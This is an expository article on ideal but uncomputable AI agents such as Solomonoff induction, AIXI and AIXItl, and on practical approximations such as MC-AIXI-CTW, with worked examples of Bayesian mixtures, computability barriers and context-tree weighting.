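# Ideal agents that cannot be run, and the attempts to approximate them

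## What makes an ideal agent impossible to run

An ideal agent, in AI theory, is a mathematical definition of a decision-maker or reasoner that provably does best by some standard, ignoring limits on computing time and memory. Theorists have proposed several since the 1960s. The best known, AIXI, weighs every computable explanation of its experience and uses the result to plan. Others search through all possible programs, rewrite their own code whenever they can prove that the change is worthwhile, or assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Nobody can run any of them as defined. Researchers have built approximations instead, some of which became working systems while others never got beyond small test problems. Much of this difference comes from what exactly makes each definition impossible to run.

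### Agents and environments

The usual framework, set out in detail in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), divides time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the full record of past actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, or probabilities of actions, after each possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on the history and the latest action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

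Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and each press pays out one coin or nothing. Button A pays with probability 0.3. Button B pays with probability 0.9 if the previous press was A, and never otherwise. After three presses, the history might be (A, nothing), (B, coin), (B, nothing). The policy "always press A" earns 0.3 coins per press on average, while the policy of alternating between A and B earns 0.6.

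An agent that does not know how the machine works has to learn as well as plan, and it gets evidence only about the actions it takes. If it begins by pressing B twice, gets nothing and settles on A for good, it never finds out what it is missing. Most practical work on learning from reward assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. The ideal agents do not make that assumption, so the whole history may matter.

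### Learning by Bayesian mixture

Nearly all of these ideals start from a list of hypotheses about the unknown environment, each with a prior weight, and the weights add up to one. After every observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. A predictor that averages the hypotheses' predictions using their current weights is a Bayesian mixture.

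Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which a quarter of the coins land heads 20% of the time, half are fair, and a quarter land heads 80% of the time. The first flip comes up heads. Multiplying each type's share of the bag by its probability of heads gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. These sum to 0.50, which was the mixture's probability of heads before the flip. Dividing each product by 0.50 gives the new weights of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. Further flips update the weights in the same way.

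| Flips so far | Weight, 20% coin | Weight, fair coin | Weight, 80% coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| one head | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.59 |
| two heads | 0.034 | 0.424 | 0.542 | 0.65 |
| ten flips, eight heads | 0.0002 | 0.225 | 0.774 | 0.73 |

How much does it cost not to know the coin? The standard measure is log loss, the penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. (Training a language model means reducing the same quantity.) With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: an event with probability one half costs one bit, and an event with probability one tenth costs 3.3. Because the probabilities of successive events multiply, the losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Write P_k(x) for the probability that hypothesis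 k gives to a sequence x, w_k for its prior weight, and ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to x. Then:

ξ(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … ≥ w_k P_k(x), because no term in the sum is negative;

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log P_k(x) + log(1/w_k), taking minus the logarithm of both sides.

So the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis k in it by at most log(1/w_k). On the ten flips above, the 80% coin has a loss of 7.22 bits and the mixture has a loss of 8.85 bits. The difference of 1.63 bits is within the bound of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which would be the same after a million flips.

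This holds for every sequence, whatever its source. But the bound cannot make up for a missing hypothesis. If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the mixture's predictions end up close to those for a fair coin, since that is the closest option in the bag. Theorists call a problem realisable when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and many of the optimality proofs depend on this condition.

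### The universal prior

A natural response is to make the list of hypotheses longer. Under the bound, this adds little loss, since a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million adds at most 20 bits in total. The list can even be infinite, provided that each entry keeps some weight. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, included every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends this choice on the grounds that any precise description of a process can be turned into an algorithm, and that every physical system we know of is computable.

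The weights come from program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because short programs can produce only a small fraction of the possible strings. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

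Solomonoff's universal prior M can be pictured as a computer that can run any program and receives random coin flips as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A given program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the programs whose output begins with x, and short programs dominate the sum. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare this definition with a Bayesian mixture over a class of hypotheses slightly wider than the computable ones. The two coincide if each hypothesis has a weight of roughly 2^(−K). Solomonoff induction uses M to predict the next symbol.

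Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence of bits. M gives every initial stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000), so by the log-loss bound its total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits. Each time M favours the wrong bit, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of loss. M therefore guesses wrongly at most 1,000 times. For random sources, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a similar result: if a predictor that knows the true source makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes E plus a number on the order of √E.

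A well-known objection is that "short" depends on the programming language. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the example of a closed box that contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit, and then the two fruits from each other, gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit one quarter. A code with one letter per object gives each a third. The choice of universal computer affects M in the same way. Changing the computer changes K by at most a fixed constant, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts that the predictions of different versions of M converge with probability one as data accumulate. But the constant can be large, so after ten zeros, one version of M may assign a high probability to another zero and a different version to a one.

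### Why no program can compute it

One way to look for K is to run every program no longer than x itself (plus a small allowance) and keep the shortest one that prints x. But some programs never halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that applies the decider to its own text and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "never halts", so either answer would be wrong. In a search for the shortest program, there is therefore no general way to tell when to give up on a candidate that is still running.

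*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) reproduces a proof that no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K for any string. We could extend it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The extension would be small, since writing down the number one million takes about 20 bits. The extended program would then be little more than 10,000 bits long, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the original program were longer than 10,000 bits, a number larger than a million would produce the same contradiction.

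Like Kolmogorov complexity K, the universal prior M is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove this from the log-loss bound, by which M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite. If M were computable, we could compute a sequence bit by bit, always choosing a bit to which M gives a probability of at most one half. M would lose at least one bit at every step, so its total loss would be infinite, which contradicts the bound.

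The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same construction in 1963 against computable predictors in general. For any computable approximation of M, there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than chance. Neth builds a dilemma on this result. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and they may then disagree forever however much evidence they share, so a defender of Solomonoff induction can no longer answer the language objection by pointing to convergence. The argument is sound, but its practical importance is less clear. Each bit of the sequence in the construction is the opposite of the one the predictor expects, and it is hard to see why weather records or newspaper text would follow that pattern. Still, a computable approximation certainly loses the guarantee that it will learn every computable sequence.

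### Three barriers

The phrase "cannot be computed" covers at least three obstacles to running an ideal agent, and AIXI, program search, the Gödel machine, logical inductors and infra-Bayesian agents do not all face the same one.

K and M are uncomputable, but they can be approximated. For K, a program can run all the candidate programs in parallel and report the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. The reported length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K and stays there. A quantity is limit computable if some program's successive guesses converge to it, even if nothing indicates when they are close. The halting problem is a simple example. A program can guess that a machine never halts, keep running it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is still "never halts", an observer cannot in general rule out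 a later change. The calculation of π also never finishes, but π is computable because the program can bound the remaining error after every digit. Fixing a long waiting time in advance does not solve the halting problem, because the longest running time among halting machines of a given size (the "Busy Beaver" function) grows faster than anything a program can calculate.

Other questions cannot be answered even by guesses of this kind, such as whether a program will go on printing output forever. Given any guessing method, one can write a program that applies the method to its own text, prints another digit whenever the current guess is "it will stop printing", and stays silent while the guess is "it will print forever". If the guesses settle on either answer, that answer is false. Computing a version of the universal prior that counts only programs with endless output requires answering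 this question. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some choices of universal computer, this version is not limit computable. They regard limit computability as the least that a useful ideal must satisfy, because no ordinary computer can even approach anything beyond it. Leike shows that AIXI in its exact form is not limit computable.

The remaining barrier is intractability. A problem is intractable if a program can solve it exactly, but the computation required grows too fast for any realistic machine. The universal prior becomes computable if we cut it off, for instance by considering only programs of 100 bits and stopping each after 1,000 steps. But there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such programs, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years, so the calculation is still intractable. Planning has the same problem. On the two-button machine, each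 press has four possible continuations (two buttons, two payouts), so looking 30 presses ahead involves more than 10¹⁸ histories. A planner can lump most of these together because only the last press matters on this machine. If the environment is a combination lock that pays out after one exact sequence of presses, a planner that can only try sequences out has no such shortcut.

An algorithm can also be impractical because of a large constant factor. One that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps for an input of size n beats one that needs n² steps only for inputs larger than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and no such input will ever exist. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". In 2026, AI systems have found faster algorithms for several classic problems, including a way to multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than the order of n log n steps. Vitalik Buterin (2026) judges in *What AI math is like* that most of these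 results, including the multiplication method, have constants too large to matter at any practical size. Still, of the three barriers, the amount of computation required is the only one that can become less of an obstacle over time. Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes, a method of correcting transmission errors, in 1960. They required far too much computation for the hardware of the time, and engineers seriously adopted them only after their rediscovery in the 1990s.

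## AIXI and its time-bounded version

Solomonoff's prior M predicts what comes next but does not act. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI learns which computable environment it is in and plans under the remaining uncertainty. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) names universal learning and stochastic planning as its two key elements, and each has its own part in the formula that defines the agent.

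### The action equation

Write aₖ for the action at step k, eₖ for what the environment returns (an observation and a reward rₖ), m for the last step that counts, and ℓ(q) for the length of a program q in bits. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a formula for AIXI's action at step t that amounts to:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

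ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ.

The brackets after max and Σ show what each ranges over, and argmax means the action that gives the maximum.

AIXI learns through ξ, the universal prior with actions as an extra input. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment, weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)). A program whose output differs from the results of past steps drops out of the sum permanently.

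The rest is planning, which is easiest to follow backwards from the last step, m. For every history that could lead up to step m, the formula averages over the possible results of each action and picks the action with the highest average. It then does the same for step m − 1, given the best choice at step m, and so on back to the present. This alternation of maximising and averaging is called expectimax.

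Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons, A and B, and only two programs still match the history so far. In the first program, which is three bits long, A always pays one coin and B pays nothing. In the second, which is five bits long, A pays one coin and B pays three. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. With one press left, A is worth 1 coin and B is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses A. With ten presses left, pressing A throughout earns 10 coins. Pressing B first earns 30 coins if the longer program is right, and 9 if it is wrong and the agent switches to A, which averages 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2. AIXI therefore tries B. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because the formula already includes the value of what the agent can do with the information. With exactly two presses left, both plans are worth 2 coins.

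The formula does not specify m, or the discount rate if the agent has no last step. It also ignores computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a large number. A program that decrypts by trying all possible factors is very short, so AIXI needs little experience to learn decryption, although the program would take far too long to run on a real machine.

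### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter and Shane Legg later proposed a formal measure of intelligence. It averages the rewards that a policy earns in all computable environments, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, using the weights of the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, that other agents can earn more than AIXI in individual environments, but none earns more on average under this prior.

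A stronger guarantee, like the error bounds for Solomonoff induction, is impossible. Hutter shows why with two environments. In one, an agent that starts with action A receives full reward forever and an agent that starts with B receives nothing forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. A predictor that guesses wrongly can do better next time, but here the first mistake is permanent, and no agent can avoid it in both environments.

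Hutter therefore wrote in 2003 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he proved weaker properties. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Its predictions of the rewards its own policy will earn also converge to the truth, but this result does not cover actions it never takes. A stronger result holds for some narrower classes of environment, such as slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. If some policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment in the class, so does a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are those environments.

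### How far AIXI is from computable

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal computer defines the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If such a program existed, we could write a computable environment that runs it, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program outputs, and gives full reward forever after the first deviation. This environment has some weight w in ξ. AIXI never deviates, so its reward is always zero, and its forecast of future reward eventually falls below w. But the expected reward for deviating is at least w, because the environment that rewards deviation still has at least that weight. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

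The paper uses the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how uncomputable AIXI is. The hierarchy ranks questions by the layers of "there is" and "for every" that they add to something a program can check. "Does this program halt?" has one layer ("there is a step at which it stops"), and "Does it print forever?" has two ("for every number n, there is a step at which it prints its nth digit"). Δ₁ contains the computable problems and Δ₂ the limit computable ones. Solving everything at Δ₃ or Δ₄ would take a machine with an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions from the level below.

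| Version of AIXI | Exactly best action | Within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| Infinite horizon, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The levels in the table are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter prove that under the original infinite-horizon definition, even an ε-optimal version of AIXI is not limit computable for some universal computers.

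Ties are one source of difficulty. A program can produce successive estimates of the values of two actions. If the values differ, the estimates eventually stay in the right order. If the values are equal, as with two presses left on the machine above, the order may flip forever, and so may the choice of action. Allowing an error of ε solves this, because the program can then keep its current choice until another action is ahead by a clear margin. The error can shrink towards zero over time.

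The other source is Hutter's infinite-horizon formula, which counts only the histories that go on forever. Some of the programs in ξ stop producing output, as if the environment had ended. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further rewards. The formula assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. Evaluating the formula requires knowing which programs print forever, which is not limit computable. The revised definition counts every reward, multiplied by the probability that it arrives. With this change, an agent with an infinite horizon that comes within ε of the best value is limit computable.

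The value that AIXI attains can be approximated from below, meaning by estimates that only rise towards the true value, but its exact action cannot in general be determined even in the limit. Genewein and colleagues' statement that algorithms can approximate AIXI "from below" and improve with more computing power is therefore compatible with the result that AIXI is not limit computable. Estimates of ξ only rise because every matching program that a search finds adds to the sum. If rewards are never negative, the expected reward of each policy can also be approximated from below, leaving out a scaling factor that is the same for every action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how to approximate the optimal value by calculating the value of every policy in parallel and keeping the highest figure so far. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force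 versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady improvement.

### AIXItl

Computable versions of AIXI consider only a limited set of programs. The simplest restricts the mixture to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, then plans by expectimax as AIXI does. Hutter considers it useless in practice because expectimax still has to go through every combination of future actions and results. In chess, it would beat any player that searches by brute force within time t, but such players are very poor.

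In Hutter's preferred version, AIXItl, the candidate programs do the planning themselves. Each is at most l bits long and chooses an action within t computation steps. It also outputs an estimate of the future reward it will earn, as judged by ξ. Each time it must act, AIXItl runs all the candidates on the current history and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

A program that always output an enormous estimate would be chosen every time, so in Hutter's design a program qualifies only if there is a proof, at most n bits long, that its estimate never exceeds its true value in any history. Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every string of n bits, checks which ones are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs they refer to. Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is then at least as high as that of any qualifying program. The preparation takes on the order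 of n² × 2ⁿ steps, and each action on the order of t × 2^l.

With l = 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, and t = one million steps, running all 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of that length takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps per action. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁰ years for each action, almost three times the age of the universe. To act once a second, the same machine could only run programs of up to about 40 bits, or five characters.

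Faster hardware barely helps, because every extra bit of length doubles the work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Together these increase the available computing power a little under fourfold a year, enough for at most two more bits. The preparation takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With proofs of only 200 bits, the preparation would take the same machine around 2 × 10³⁹ years.

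Hutter also notes that AIXItl is guaranteed to match only programs that can justify their actions with a high, provable estimate, and a good program may lack a short proof or any proof at all. He adds that AIXItl may switch programs at any step, and a program that plays chess well may do badly from a position that another program built up.

In his 2016 thesis, Leike constructs a case in which AIXItl fails completely. He takes a universal computer and adds a routine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic. If the routine ever found one, the computer would output an estimate above the maximum possible value. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the computer behaves exactly as before. But a proof that some program never overestimates its value would also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,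 arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no program qualifies, however large l, t and n are.

Leike's modified computer is contrived, but he also objects more generally that AIXItl is needlessly complicated, because the limit-computable version of AIXI already yields a computable agent if we stop the calculation after a fixed time. That agent converges to AIXI as the time limit grows. Hutter expected AIXItl to converge to AIXI as well, "in some sense", but did not prove it.

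### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

Hutter used a similar combination of proof search and program execution for computing in general. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem. Take any program that provably solves the problem, and let T(x) be a proven limit on its running time for input x. Hutter's algorithm needs at most

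5 × T(x) + d × (the time to calculate T(x)) + c

steps, where d and c do not depend on x. This holds for every such program at once, including those nobody has discovered.

The algorithm runs three processes in parallel. The first uses 10% of the computing time to go through all possible proofs and list every program that provably solves the problem, together with its time limit. The second uses another 10% to calculate these limits for the given input and find the lowest. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, starting afresh each time with whichever program then has the lowest limit. Because the number of steps doubles, time spent on slower programs increases the total running time by only a constant factor.

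Multiplying two n × n matrices by the textbook method takes about 2n³ steps. If there is a method that provably takes a multiple of n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough matrices within about five times that number. But the constant c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length in bits of the proof that the fast program works. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c is around 10³⁰⁹ steps. The constant d is also exponential, in the length of the program and its time limit. Hutter's method is therefore an extreme example of a galactic algorithm. Hutter hoped that using good theorem provers instead of a blind search through all proofs would reduce the constants. He noted that Levin search, an older universal method that also has a huge constant factor, had solved some real learning problems when researchers applied it carefully.

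### Bad universal priors

In 2003 Hutter called uncomputability AIXI's major drawback and wrote that the agent depends only slightly on the choice of universal computer. For prediction, the choice adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that no such limit exists for an agent that acts.

The main example in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" is the "dogmatic prior". It takes any computable policy, such as "always press A", and adds a hypothesis to AIXI's prior ξ. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. Suppose the hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 and the original ξ a weight of 0.005. After rescaling, the agent starts out 99% certain that deviating ends all reward. Both hypotheses make the same predictions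 as long as the agent follows the policy, so the evidence never changes these weights. With total reward scaled to between 0 and 1, the expected value of deviating is at most about 0.0099, even if pressing B would in fact give the maximum reward every time. If the expected value of continuing to press A stays at 0.02, AIXI presses A forever.

The new mixture is still a universal prior, and it predicts almost as well as the old one. Since the original ξ keeps a weight of 0.005, the extra log loss totals less than 8 bits on any sequence. But the same change makes the agent lose almost all the reward it could have earned.

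A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow even a bad policy. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing gets half of them right. This problem disappears when the horizon is a single step, because the prospect of future losses cannot affect the choice. A different prior, the "indifference prior", makes every policy optimal for any finite lifetime. It mixes the agent's actions with random bits, so that the average reward does not depend on what the agent does.

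These constructions make AIXI's optimality much less meaningful. An AIXI built on one universal computer can have an intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum if a different computer defines the score, and some universal computer gives a policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum. Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it, including "always press A". For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives full reward to the first and nothing to the second from the moment their actions differ, so the rival cannot do at least as well everywhere.

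The objection that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior is hard to make precise, because there is no accepted test of which universal computers are natural. Leike and Hutter agree that the ones behind these examples are not. One proposal is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen computer and a standard one, but then the standard has to be chosen. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concluded that any natural class would have to exclude computers that give arbitrary weights to other universal computers, but this condition does not settle which computer to choose.

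Even with unlimited computing power, how well AIXI acts would therefore depend on its prior, and the theory does not specify which universal prior to use. More experience does not reliably make up for a bad prior, which can keep the agent from ever trying the better actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, until the work on priors showed otherwise.

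The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Another method is BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero, whichever universal prior it starts with. But the shortfall is measured against the best that is still possible from the agent's current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap where no action earns any reward has no shortfall. BayesExp must also keep taking exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

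## MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI

AIXItl would need billions of years to choose a single action, because it runs every program up to a given length. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2010) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that chooses one within seconds on an ordinary workstation. It replaces the two halves of AIXI's formula separately. For planning it uses ρUCT, a Monte Carlo (MC) method that samples possible futures at random instead of going through all of them. For learning it uses context-tree weighting (CTW), a prediction algorithm from 1995 that averages over a very large but restricted set of hypotheses.

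### Planning by sampling

With |A| possible actions, |X| possible percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward) and a horizon of m steps, exact expectimax takes on the order of (|A| × |X|)^m operations. In one of the test problems, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and each step takes 11 bits to encode (two for the action, four for the observation and five for the reward). Looking eight steps ahead means 2⁸⁸ branches, or about 3 × 10²⁶. A machine that checked a billion billion branches a second would take about ten years to choose each move.

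ρUCT extends UCT, a search method that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 and that early strong Go programs used. It simulates one possible future at a time, drawing each percept at random from the agent's current model of the environment (the ρ in the name). The simulated futures form a tree whose root is the real history so far. Every node stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and the average reward they went on to collect.

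Suppose the mouse has run some simulations and starts another. At the root it picks a move, say "up", and the model produces a percept with a wall on the left and a reward of −1, the usual reward for a step. The mouse then picks "right" and again gets −1. If the tree does not yet contain the resulting history, the search adds a node for it. From there the mouse makes six random moves, for eight simulated steps in all. If those six include one bump into a wall (−10), one piece of cheese (+10) and four ordinary steps, the simulation's total reward is −6. The search then updates the averages along the path. If nine earlier simulations that began with "up" had averaged 4, the new average is (9 × 4 − 6) / 10 = 3. When time runs out, the mouse takes the real action with the highest average at the root.

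The choice of moves inside the tree has to balance two needs. The search should spend most of its time on promising moves, but an early run of bad luck should not rule out a good one. ρUCT picks the action a with the highest value of

(average return of a) / (m × the range of possible rewards) + C × √(log T / Tₐ),

where T counts the visits to the current node, Tₐ counts how often the search has tried a there, and C is a constant. Say the search has tried one action 90 times with a scaled average of 0.60, and another 10 times with an average of 0.50. If C is 1, the scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action again. If C is 0.1, they are 0.62 and 0.57, and it stays with the first. A small C therefore produces a deep and narrow tree, and a large C a shallow and bushy one.

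During a simulation, the agent also updates its model as if the imagined percepts were real, then undoes the changes. This lets the planner account for the value of information, as exact expectimax does.

Sampling saves computation by skipping nearly all possible futures. With 500 simulations, the mouse imagines 4,000 steps per move instead of 3 × 10²⁶ branches. Veness and colleagues relied on Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that the averages converge to the exact expectimax values as the number of simulations grows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, showed that this proof is incomplete. The returns at a node depend on choices further down the tree, which keep changing as the search learns, so they are not independent samples and their averages may settle more slowly than the proof assumed. Their own proof works if the bonus for rarely tried actions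 grows faster, roughly with √T in place of log T, and it covers problems in which the agent can see the full state of the environment. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, also had to change the bonus to extend the proof to search over histories of actions and observations, the setting of ρUCT. They gave the first probabilistic bounds in that setting for a finite number of simulations.

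Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree in which stopping at the first of D steps pays 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second pays 1 − 2/D, and so on down to zero, while continuing to the end pays 1. Until the search has reached the end, each further step looks worse than stopping. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the original proofs. Its bound implies that in a tree of depth 32, even a search with the faster-growing bonus needs more than 10³⁰⁸ simulations to find the best path, although there are only about 4.3 billion paths. With the logarithmic bonus, the number is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with depth. MC-AIXI-CTW's test problems used horizons of 2 to 12 steps, which leaves much less room for such cases.

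### Suffix trees

The planner needs a model that it can sample from thousands of times per move. Veness and colleagues encoded all experience as a string of bits and built the model out of prediction suffix trees. A suffix tree reads the most recent bits, starting with the latest, and their values determine how far back it reads. In one example from the paper, the tree predicts directly if the last bit was 1, and checks the bit before it if the last bit was 0. After the string 1110, it reaches the leaf for "a 0 preceded by a 1", which gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

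The agent has to learn the probabilities at the leaves. It uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which needs only two counters per leaf. After a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This gives ½ with no data, ¾ after a single 1, and ⅚ after two 1s. The formula is itself a Bayesian mixture, like the bag of coins in the first section, but it includes coins of every possible bias and gives somewhat more weight to strongly biased ones.

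The agent does not know which tree is right either, so CTW averages over every tree up to a maximum depth D, giving more weight to smaller trees.

### A worked example of CTW

With a maximum depth of one bit, only two trees are possible for the string 0101010. The first 0 serves only as context, which leaves the six bits 101010 to predict. One tree treats all six as flips of a single coin, regardless of the bit before. The other uses one coin after a 0 and a different coin after a 1.

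| Context | Bits that followed it | KT probability of those bits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | ½ × ¼ × ½ × ⅜ × ½ × 5/12 = 5/1024 |
| last bit was 0 | 1, 1, 1 | ½ × ¾ × ⅚ = 5/16 |
| last bit was 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ½ × ¾ × ⅚ = 5/16 |

The tree that ignores the past gives the string a probability of 5/1024, or about 0.005. The tree that splits gives it 5/16 × 5/16 = 25/256, or about 0.098. CTW combines them with equal weights:

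½ × 5/1024 + ½ × 25/256 = 105/2048 ≈ 0.051.

Of this total, the first tree contributes 5 parts in 105 and the second 100, so their weights are now about 5% and 95%. The first tree gives a probability of ½ that the next bit is 1. The last bit was a 0, so the second tree gives (3 + ½) / (3 + 1) = ⅞. The weighted average is 6/7, or about 0.86. CTW gets the same figure without tracking weights, by dividing the probability of the string with an extra 1 at the end (90/2048) by the probability of the string so far (105/2048).

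For deeper trees, CTW applies the same step at every node, starting from the bottom:

P(node) = ½ × KT(node) + ½ × P(child for 0) × P(child for 1).

Nodes at the maximum depth have no children, so their P(node) is the KT probability. The result at the root is exactly the Bayesian mixture over all the trees. This works because a tree that splits at a node can pair any subtree on the 0 side with any subtree on the 1 side. The sum over all the pairs therefore equals the sum for one side times the sum for the other, just as ac + ad + bc + bd = (a + b) × (c + d), so each node has to store only one total for everything below it.

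Each extra level of depth squares the number of trees and adds one, so there are 2 trees of depth at most one, 5 of depth at most two, then 26, 677 and 458,330. At depth 32, the smallest limit in the experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. CTW updates only 33 nodes per bit at that depth, because a new bit changes only the nodes whose context matches the latest bits, and there is one on each level. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter paper on the same agent, compare the two methods for a general depth D, with on the order of 2^(2^D) steps for the direct calculation and D steps for CTW.

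The factors of ½ in the recursion also fix the prior. A tree's weight is 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the length of a code that describes the tree's shape, using one bit for each split and one for each leaf above the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of two, the tree that ignores the past has a weight of ½ and the other four have ⅛ each. Γ takes the place of Kolmogorov complexity in AIXI, but unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it can be computed.

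### Adding actions and percepts

Plain CTW predicts a single stream of bits. An agent has to predict percepts but chooses its own actions, so Veness and colleagues add the action bits to the history as context without predicting them or updating any counter for them. The result is a mixture of environments in the same sense as AIXI's ξ.

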